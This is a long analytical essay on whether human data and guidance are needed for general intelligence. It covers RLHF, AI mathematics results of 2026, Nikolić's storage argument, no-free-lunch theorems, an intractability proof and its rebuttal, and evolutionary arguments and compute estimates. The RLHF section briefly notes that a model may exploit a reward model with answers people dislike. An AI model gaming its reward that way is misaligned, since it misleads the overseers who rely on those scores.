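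In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. The comparison is loose because pretraining gives the model the correct token whatever it predicted, and the prediction has no effect on the rest of the text. A reinforcement learner gets feedback only on the action it took, and that action changes the situation it faces next. Patel also expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas, in which case both approaches would work but human data would come first.

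### Human feedback and Nikolić's teaching

People also guide language models after pretraining by judging their answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same request. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer raters will prefer. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Arslan (2025), in *Artificial Human Intelligence*, classifies this as "human-assisted" AI, in which people's input is essential to how well or how safely the system works.

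Trainers in Nikolić's AI-Kindergarten would also judge behaviour, but he wanted their judgements to improve the rules by which the machine learns. Suppose a trainer corrects a machine that has put a toy in the wrong box. Ordinary feedback makes that mistake and similar ones less likely. Nikolić wanted the correction to also help the machine learn faster the next time someone gave it a new set of toys.

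Teaching also comes earlier in AI-Kindergarten. Raters work with a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and they mostly steer abilities it has. Nikolić's trainers would start with a machine that could do almost nothing and teach it in stages, much as a child learns. Arslan counts such developmental lessons as "human-inspired" design, so AI-Kindergarten would belong in both of his categories.

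Feedback on a pretrained model needs far less human time. If raters make 100,000 comparisons, the resulting reward model can score millions more answers without them. But the language model may find answers that the reward model scores highly and people would dislike. Raters also cannot reward a good answer they fail to recognise, which is one way human guidance could hold a machine back.

### Whether human data sets a ceiling

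Silver expects companies that rely on language models to fall short of superintelligence. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (April 2026), he compares human data to a fossil fuel that has provided "an amazing shortcut", and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel.

Good human text may run out, as fossil fuel does. Genewein and colleagues think companies may overcome this shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data from the models' own interactions, both in simulations and in the real world. That data would be Silver's renewable fuel, but the models would have started with human text. Patel used the same metaphor on his podcast to defend starting with human text, pointing out that burning fossil fuels did not lead civilisation to a dead end.

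A shortage of text would slow progress, but Silver's contrast between learning from human intelligence and building one's own suggests a more serious limit. A model trained on human knowledge might be unable to get beyond it. This would be true of a system that could only repeat what people typically write, but a language model can also combine ideas from fields that no single person has studied together, and it can make many attempts. If a model finds the right idea for a proof once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once in 3,000 independent attempts. An occasional success is enough if there is a reliable way to tell good proofs from bad ones.

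### New mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is therefore a good place to test the claim, though the first apparent breakthrough was not real. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, had listed these problems as open because he did not know of any solutions.

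A genuine result followed in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), nine mathematicians worked on the result, and Bloom was a named author of the paper that verified it.

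In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* attributes the results to Astra and reports complaints about the company's academic standards. If the results hold up, they are directly relevant to Silver's claim, because Astra, like other large language models, learned from human text.

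The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published nothing on more than nine in ten of them. The average result took as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI has not named the model and may have trained it differently from Astra, but nothing suggests that OpenAI trained it without human text.

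OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which left 719. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised another 14 and had translated about 42 percent of the main results into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. That would be roughly 156 results if each of the 372 families contains one main result. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results were published without full verification.

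The share that outside mathematicians have confirmed is unknown, and the 42 percent does not measure it. OpenAI supplied the Lean versions itself. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper and that nobody has proved it before. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

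OpenAI's earlier solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, shows why the translation matters. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have produced two different proofs. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which it denies. If the accusation is true, the result is weaker evidence of what the model could discover without their work.

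Experts who have looked at the October manuscripts disagree about their quality, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most to turn out correct or fixable, but also expected some errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, but Michael Douglas of Harvard said their publication began a new era for mathematics.

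Even if many of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong, the May result refutes the claim that a model trained on human text can never go beyond what people know. There might still be such a limit for new concepts, a possibility Genewein and colleagues call the Abstraction Barrier. A counterexample to an old conjecture is a weak test of that possibility, since people had already supplied the question and the concepts needed to state it. At the end of October, OpenAI claimed a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. After the proof became public, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the claim to have solved half of the prize problem was untrue, and that he saw few of the new ideas the problem will need.

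These results also depend on more than imitation. OpenAI's recent models go through reinforcement learning after pretraining and can spend hours on a single problem. Mathematics suits this combination because a computer can often check a proof, whereas a new drug has to go through a trial.

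## Is the number of possible situations the obstacle?

A mathematics problem has a fixed statement, but everyday situations rarely repeat exactly. A driver meets combinations of cars, people, weather and light that she has never seen before, and she copes with nearly all of them. No brain or computer could store an answer for every such combination. Perhaps a machine needs a way of handling variety that evolution found and engineers have missed. Nikolić quantified this argument in 2015 and concluded that no new learning algorithm could bring an ordinary neural network of reasonable size to human-level intelligence.

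### Nikolić's calculation

He starts from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, the principle that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must counter. Suppose a greenhouse can become too hot, too cold or too dry, and each problem needs a different remedy. A controller that can open a window and turn on a heater, but cannot water the plants, will fail whenever the greenhouse is too dry.

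A machine could produce plenty of variety by acting at random, so Nikolić counts only responses that reflect knowledge of the environment. He relies on the good regulator theorem, under which a controller succeeds only if it is a good model of what it controls. Because a model takes up memory, he treats memory as the limit on useful variety.

Like Zador, he assumes the brain has 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. At 4.6 bits each, they store 4.6 × 10^14 bits. He equates this with about 2.4 × 10^15 states, and takes that as the most situations a brain could tell apart without further learning. His example is H.M., a patient who could no longer form long-term memories after brain surgery but could still hold a conversation or follow a film.

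An adult has to deal with far more variety than that, according to Nikolić. He assumes that an educated English speaker knows 15,000 words, including 8,250 nouns, 3,000 verbs and 3,000 adjectives. The number of possible sentences of the form noun, verb, noun is

8,250 × 3,000 × 8,250 ≈ 2 × 10^11

and an adjective before each noun raises it to

2 × 10^11 × 3,000 × 3,000 ≈ 2 × 10^18

This is several hundred times his figure for the brain. He admits that most of these sentences are nonsense, but people can still tell any two of them apart.

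His estimate for vision is larger still. People can keep three or four objects in mind at once, and he assumes that they know 10,000 categories of object. That gives 10^12 combinations of three objects and 10^16 of four. If each object can also appear in 10,000 sizes, 10,000 colours and 10,000 positions, he calculates, the totals rise to 10^48 and 10^64.

Nikolić's solution, in his theory of practopoiesis, is an extra level of adaptation that would let stored concepts reorganise the brain's network in less than a second. He assumes 10^12 states for the concepts and 10^10 for the part of the network that changes, and multiplies them to get 10^22. He says a brain without this level would have to weigh 15 million kilograms to produce as much variety.

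### Bits are not states

The most serious error is in the step from bits to states. A synapse that stores 4.6 bits has about 24 distinguishable strengths, because 2^4.6 ≈ 24. Nikolić's figure of 2.4 × 10^15 is 24 times the number of synapses, so he has added up the settings of separate parts. Independent settings multiply. A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, not 40. In the same way, the synapses have

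24^(10^14) ≈ 10^(1.4 × 10^14)

joint settings, a number with about 140 trillion digits. Fourteen synapses already have more joint settings than there are five-word sentences in his estimate, and 35 synapses have more than 10^48.

Several of his other figures do not follow from his assumptions either.

| Quantity | Nikolić's figure | What his assumptions give |
|---|---|---|
| Joint settings of the brain's synapses | 2.4 × 10^15 | About 10^(1.4 × 10^14) |
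| Memory equal to 4.6 × 10^14 bits | About 500 terabytes | 57.5 terabytes |
| Different texts of a million letters | 10^156 | About 10^1,415,000 |
| Scenes with three objects | 10^48 | 10^24 |
| Scenes with four objects | 10^64 | 10^32 |
| Brains that weigh 15 million kilograms together | More than everyone alive has | 10 million |

The error about scenes affects his conclusion. With 10,000 categories and 10,000 forms, each object has 10^8 possibilities, so three objects have (10^8)^3, or 10^24. His three-level system has only 10^22 states, so it fails his own test, even though the correction makes the test much easier. He does say that the 10^22 could be increased, whereas he thinks a two-level system would have to become impossibly large to reach such figures.

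The third level looks so powerful mainly because he counts inconsistently. He multiplies the states of different levels but adds the settings of synapses within a level. He also gets the 15-million-kilogram brain this way, by assuming that doubling the variety means doubling the brain. But one extra synapse multiplies the number of joint settings by 24.

However, the corrected number, 24^(10^14), doesn't prove that a brain can handle every scene. It counts the different brains that learning might have produced, and a brain that has stopped learning keeps only one setting of its synapses. The number of situations that brain can tell apart depends on the activity of its neurons. If each neuron is either active or silent, 61 neurons have 2^61, or about 2.3 × 10^18, patterns of activity. That is enough to give each five-word sentence its own pattern, and H.M. had billions of neurons.

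### Storing answers and working them out

A better version of the argument does not depend on the miscounted states. Nikolić suggests thinking of memory as a set of templates that the brain compares with whatever it sees or hears. If every situation needed its own template, the brain would be much too small. Storing even one bit for each five-word sentence would take 2 × 10^18 bits, roughly 4,000 times his estimate of the brain's memory. Nobody could learn all the templates either. A person who heard a new five-word sentence every second for 80 years would hear about 2.5 billion, roughly one in every billion possible sentences of that length.

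But a system that can work out its answers does not need to store them. A computer chip that adds two 64-bit numbers gives the right result for all 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible pairs. A table of all the answers would need more than 10^40 bits. The chip adds as children do on paper, one column at a time. In each column it adds two digits and the carry from the previous column to get one digit of the answer and a new carry. Five logic gates, the simplest parts of a digital circuit, are enough for each column, so 320 gates are enough for all 64 columns. Doubling the length of the numbers squares the number of cases but only doubles the size of the circuit.

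The structure of language also reduces the storage needed. The meaning of a new sentence depends largely on the meanings of its words and the way grammar combines them, so a speaker who knows 15,000 words and the grammar can understand sentences she has never heard. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 easily tells five-word sentences apart, with about one four-hundredth of the memory Nikolić assigns to the brain. This is direct evidence against his claim that a network with fixed weights could not distinguish most such sentences.

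A Go network likewise does not store an answer for each of the game's 10^170 or so positions. It could not, since the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, a figure Nikolić himself cites. The network uses the same weights to calculate an answer for any position, but unlike the adding circuit, it may calculate a wrong one. The circuit works in every case because addition follows one exact rule. KataGo learned something that works in nearly all ordinary games but fails when an opponent builds a trap around a ring of stones.

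None of this breaks Ashby's law, which only requires enough distinct responses. A machine can easily produce these by combining a few parts. A 26-letter keyboard can produce about 2.5 × 10^18 different 13-letter strings, more than the number of five-word sentences. Choosing the right response is the difficult part, and a short rule can model the environment well enough to do it.

Nikolić's argument does hold where the right answers follow no pattern. Suppose a decision depends on a number of yes-or-no facts, and the answer for each combination of facts is unrelated to the others. With 48 facts there are 2^48, or about 2.8 × 10^14, combinations, so a brain with 4.6 × 10^14 bits could store a yes or no for each. With 49 facts there would be too many combinations to store. No algorithm would help, because there would be no pattern from which to compute the answers. His calculation is also a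 reminder that nobody can train or test a machine on every situation it will meet, so it has to generalise from the cases it has seen.

Nikolić makes a more promising point in his longer account of practopoiesis, where he argues that the general knowledge a system starts with limits everything it can learn later. He identifies this limit with inductive bias and, in animals, traces it to the genes.

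### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, a set of mathematical results, seem to support him. Suppose a lamp is connected to three switches, which have eight possible settings. You have tried six of them, and each time the lamp was on exactly when the first switch was on. One learner predicts that this pattern will continue for the last two settings, and another predicts that the lamp will now do the opposite. The lamp could behave in four ways across those two settings.

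| Behaviour in the two untried settings | Correct predictions, pattern continues | Correct predictions, pattern reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the pattern in both | 2 | 0 |
| Follows it in the first only | 1 | 1 |
| Follows it in the second only | 1 | 1 |
| Follows it in neither | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four behaviours are equally likely, the sensible learner and the perverse one both do only as well as a coin toss. The same is true with any number of switches and any method of learning. For every possible world in which a prediction about an untried case is correct, there is another, identical except for that case, in which the prediction is wrong. A learner can do better than chance only if some worlds are more likely than others and its assumptions fit the likely ones.

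A learner therefore needs a prior that suits our world. Evolution seems the likely source of such a prior only if the prior has to contain detailed knowledge. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that a much more general preference, for simple explanations over complicated ones, helps a great deal.

Its measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. Most strings have no such program. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. The no-free-lunch theorems weight all worlds equally, so almost all the weight goes to worlds that look like random noise. The problems people care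 about, by contrast, share a great deal of structure, and the paper argues that neural networks have biases well suited to it.

The value of simplicity is clearest for an ideal learner that answers yes-or-no questions. It starts with every possible rule and gives each one a weight that halves with each extra bit in its description. With a suitable code for the rules, the weights add up to no more than 1. For each new case, the learner predicts the answer whose supporting rules have the most total weight, then discards every rule that turns out to be wrong.

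Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the rules behind the mistaken prediction had at least half of it. After M mistakes, no more than 2^-M is left. The true rule is never wrong, so it keeps its starting weight, which is 2^-K if its description is K bits long. Therefore

2^-K ≤ 2^-M, and so M ≤ K

A learner faced with a 1,000-bit rule will make at most 1,000 mistakes, whether there are a million possible situations or 10^170, because the limit depends only on the length of the rule.

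Guidance can still be very valuable to such a learner, because it leaves less of the rule to find. Suppose, unrealistically, that a machine needed all 6 × 10^9 bits of the human genome to learn as a child does. If it had to discover them from a preference for simplicity alone, it could make up to 6 billion mistakes, which would take 190 years at one per second. Supplying half the bits would halve that limit. But the bits would be equally useful from any source, whether a genome, a textbook or an earlier machine.

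The ideal learner also needs an impossible amount of computation, because it has to check every candidate rule, and there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, rules of 1,000 bits. Real neural networks avoid this by adjusting one set of weights step by step, but no theorem guarantees that they will find a good rule. The evidence that their biases suit the real world is empirical. Similar networks have learned to handle pictures, text and board games, which would be surprising if these tasks had nothing in common.

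### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Even with enough memory and data, then, a learner may need too much time to find the right rule. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that this defeats any attempt to learn human-like behaviour from examples. It presents its argument as a thought experiment about an engineer called Dr. Ingenia.

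Dr. Ingenia can collect perfect examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She also knows that a suitable program exists, because van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. Her task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

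Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a person might show in situation s, so the fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. The program has to beat that chance by a margin ε(n), where n is the number of bits in the description of a situation. This margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

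That is a very low standard. If half of all behaviours are suitable, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the program has to be right only 50.01 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method can fail in most attempts, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible in the same sense.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, whereas one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. More precisely, they claim the task is NP-hard. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

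The proof depends on a more artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of bits x with a single bit y, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

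Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
2. Run it many times and test each program it produces on new examples.
3. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

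If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that at least beats chance. If no program can beat chance, the method will find none that does. The procedure would therefore give the right answer quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so there can be no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

They conclude from this that any AI engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that behaves very differently from people when tested properly. They also argue that building separate models of language, perception and reasoning would not help, because combining them would amount to a fast solution to the whole problem.

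### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof concerns the wrong problem. The examples in the thought experiment come from human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any source that a fast process could generate. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which a method doesn't need to do to imitate people.

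A problem can be hard in general but easy in particular cases. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns is NP-hard, but it is trivial if all the towns lie along one straight road. Human behaviour is also a special case. For example, a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess. The general problem is hard because it includes sources such as cryptographic functions, which can turn every input into an apparently random output. Van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that ordinary behaviour contains anything like such a function.

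Guerzhoy supports his objection by applying the proof to other tasks. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, the rest of the proof would stay the same, and it would prove that machines cannot learn to classify these photographs, which they have already learned to do. It would also prove that machines cannot learn to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey, which is easy for pictures of any size. The brightness example therefore holds even if intractability only shows up in large problems and ImageNet photographs are still small ones.

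Van Rooij and colleagues require that a fast process be able to generate the examples. This restriction makes sense if human thought is a fast computation, but Guerzhoy replies that it is far too weak because it still allows strings of symbols that no person would ever write.

A more promising defence is that people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, so human behaviour may include hard functions. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads. If they write down the intermediate steps, the steps can become part of the data and make learning easier. If someone hides the steps, the task may be impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, neither a machine nor another person can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key.

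The objection defeats the claim that learning human-like behaviour is provably intractable. It does not show that such learning is feasible, as Guerzhoy says. A valid proof of intractability would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done, and rule out every prior that might make the task easier. Children give us good reason to doubt that anyone could produce such a proof. They learn to behave like other people from a limited number of examples, helped by an inherited brain that would be useless for learning cryptographic functions. The theorem is compatible with this, because a learner can fail on most conceivable sources and still succeed on the one it suits.

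Other impossibility arguments concern the world's unpredictability more than the time it takes to learn. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), for example, argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no achievable model could produce intelligent behaviour in open-ended environments.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

If every learner suits some problems better than others, general intelligence may not exist at all. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued about this in public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

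LeCun used chess as an example, saying that people are bad at it because they lack the memory and speed to search through many lines of play. Hassabis answered that it was amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and airliners. He also accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means performing well in every environment that a computer could simulate.

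They disagree less about mathematics than you would expect from their tone. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepts that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent. He claims that a brain resembles a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

LeCun and three co-authors responded two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are equivalent to Turing machines, but think it would make little difference if they were, because people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They add that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human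 standards, since programs that play much better are not hard to write.

They are right about the fraction. A brain with the memory in Nikolić's estimate could not store most of the possible rules for a decision that depends on 49 yes-or-no facts. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines does not overcome this, because a machine that can run any program may still be unable to find the right one in a reasonable time. But almost all of the rules that people cannot learn are patternless, and no one would want to learn them, so they have little bearing on whether an intelligence is general in the usual sense of coping with a wide range of useful tasks, including new ones.

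Hassabis's point about invention is stronger evidence for that kind of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues describe people as excellent at adapting within the range of tasks they evolved for. Calculus and aircraft design are hard to fit into that range unless it is very broad. Natural selection never prepared people for these tasks in particular, though people may do them less well than an ideal machine would.

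Goldfeder and colleagues would judge AI by how quickly it learns new skills and how many it can learn, including useful skills that humans lack. They say such learning will require strong assumptions about the world, so they agree with Nikolić that what a learner begins with matters. Unlike him, they would not look for these assumptions in biology. They expect machines to acquire generic knowledge through self-supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict some parts of its data from others, and to use models of the world to plan and take on new tasks.

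## Could a blind search find general intelligence?

A learner needs a prior that suits the world, and natural selection produced one without any advance information about the world. Genes changed at random, and changes that helped animals survive and reproduce became more common. If a blind process could produce human intelligence, a computer might do the same without borrowing anything from brains or people. In his case for biology, Nikolić assumes that the search would take too much computation to succeed. Whether he is right depends on how lucky evolution was and how much of the process engineers would have to repeat.

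### The evolutionary argument

In 1976, Hans Moravec compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers later put the evolutionary argument in a simple form:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary physical means.
2. If evolution could do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.
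3. So human-level AI is probably coming before long.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success suggests that the problem is not extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it by their own methods. In the second, engineers would run an evolutionary process on a computer fast enough to do in years what took nature hundreds of millions. Both assume that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, which our existence cannot show.

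Everyone who wonders how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would look back and find that evolution had produced them. They would find the same thing if intelligence were almost certain to evolve, so they can't infer the odds from their own existence. This is an observation selection effect, like trying to estimate the odds of a lottery by asking only the winners whether they won.

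If evolution succeeded by a fluke, the case for guidance is stronger. The online essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* argues that the crucial part of human intelligence may be so hard to find that nobody could find it again, so engineers would have to extract it from the brain. The essay's author later called its treatment of selection effects badly oversimplified. Still, the luckier evolution was, the more valuable its results are. Engineers need not take those results directly from the brain, because human writing also contains some of them.

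Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You wake up in room 7. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who exists. With heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but with tails the chance was only 1 percent, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for tails, because tails creates 100 times as many people. This cancels out the evidence from your room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

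The self-indication assumption strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains far more observers. In the example of one planet in 10^1000, the assumption makes the easy hypothesis 10^1000 times more credible. No fossil evidence could outweigh a factor that large, which is a good reason to distrust the conclusion, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will find it objectionable. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, we learn almost nothing about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve from the fact that we did, but we can still learn about it from other facts about life on Earth.

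### Clever animals and the timing of evolution

Observers will always find that each step towards their own intelligence happened at least once, but they will not necessarily find that it also happened in another branch of life. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same trait, is therefore evidence that the trait is fairly easy to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also became clever. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution apparently did not need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to an animal as clever as a crow.

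Luck could still have played a part before and after this. In a set of slides, Shulman lists the possibilities: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the step from a crow or chimpanzee to a human may be very hard, or the worm-like ancestor may by chance have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. We cannot tell which is true from the existence of clever animals.

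The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. Robin Hanson imagined someone who has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly every attempt fails, but in the rare successes the three hardest locks take about the same time, because anyone who spent much longer on one of them would have run out of time. We therefore can't tell from a successful attempt how hard each of these locks was. We can get a better idea of how many there were, because the time left at the end is usually about as long as each hard lock took.

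The physicist Brandon Carter had applied similar reasoning to life in 1983. In his hard-steps model, intelligent life requires a series of events, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where n such steps all happen within the habitable period T, the last one happens on average at

T × n / (n + 1)

Humans appeared about 80 percent of the way through Earth's habitable period. This fits four hard steps, which, if all completed within that period, would on average finish 4/5 of the way through. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21 percent of planets with intelligent life would have produced it as early as Earth did. Evolution therefore probably did not depend on hundreds of lucky accidents. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those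 of chimpanzees, but the timing can't show how hard that step was.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. People consider these events improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. But a trait may have evolved several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. Or the first lineage may have occupied the available space and kept others from following, or changed the environment so that nothing could repeat the step.

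Mills and colleagues propose that humans appeared late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere has reliably held for only about the last 9 percent of its history. If intelligent life could not have appeared much earlier, its late appearance is not evidence that its evolution required improbable steps. They offer this explanation as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not as a disproof of it.

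Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the model but adds such delays to it. If the planet spends a total time D changing before further steps can happen, the average time of the last step becomes

(n × T + D) / (n + 1)

With a habitable period of 5.7 billion years and delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit for Earth is n ≈ 2.7, which means two or three hard steps instead of four. Watson counts the appearance of humans as one of them, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Astronomers may eventually be able to test the model, which predicts that oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by photosynthesis are very rare on other planets. Mills and colleagues' alternative predicts that such atmospheres are common on planets where life has had long enough to develop.

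Much of this dispute doesn't matter for AI, because engineers don't have to invent photosynthesis or complex cells. Both could have been flukes without making intelligence any harder to build. Among the usual candidates, only the appearance of humans directly concerns the design of brains. Mills and colleagues question whether even that was a fluke, since tool use, problem-solving and social learning all occur in other animals, and our ancestors may have driven their closest rivals to extinction. This evidence makes it less likely that intelligence was a fluke, but it does not rule out one very lucky step between apes and people.

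### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Suppose that evolution was not especially lucky. A computer might then repeat its work, if anyone could afford the computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the cost of simulating only the nervous systems. They start with 10^19 insects, give each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to include other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons alive at any time. They then fit a billion years of evolution into one year, so the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. A very detailed model of a neuron takes about 10^10 operations per second, so the total comes to

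10^25 × 10^9 × 10^10 = 10^44 operations per second

They put the lower end of the range at 10^31, using cruder models of neurons. But their figures give 10^34, because the crudest model they mention still takes about one operation per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. They concluded that another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

These figures are speeds for a computer that runs for a year. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, instead estimates the total number of operations needed to train transformative AI (TAI) by comparing the task with several biological processes, including evolution. Her figure for evolution is roughly 10^41. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors*, it represents the computation done by all animals. Commenters on the forum post *A concern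 about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* use a figure of about 10^25 operations per second for all the nervous systems alive at once. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, that comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations, close to Cotra's figure.

Cotra did not expect engineers to need this much. She gave more weight to estimates based on training a network about as powerful as the brain. The medians of those estimates range from about 10^31 to 10^38.

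Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimated in 2025 that the largest training run so far, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's figure for evolution is 2 × 10^14 times larger. If the largest runs grew fivefold every year, closing the gap would take

ln(2 × 10^14) / ln 5 ≈ 20.5 years

which means until about 2046. But growth this fast cannot continue for so long, because it depends on companies spending more and more. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper every 6.7 years, which matches the rate of hardware progress that Shulman and Bostrom cite. After 20.5 years, it would be about 1,100 times cheaper. A run that costs $500 million today would grow into one that costs nearly 10^20 dollars, or hundreds of thousands of times the yearly output of the world economy. With constant spending, cheaper hardware alone would take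 about 96 years to close the gap.

Better algorithms could shorten the wait. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2025 review by John Crox found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. But this algorithmic progress was in training neural networks, and it may not reduce the compute needed to simulate evolution as much.

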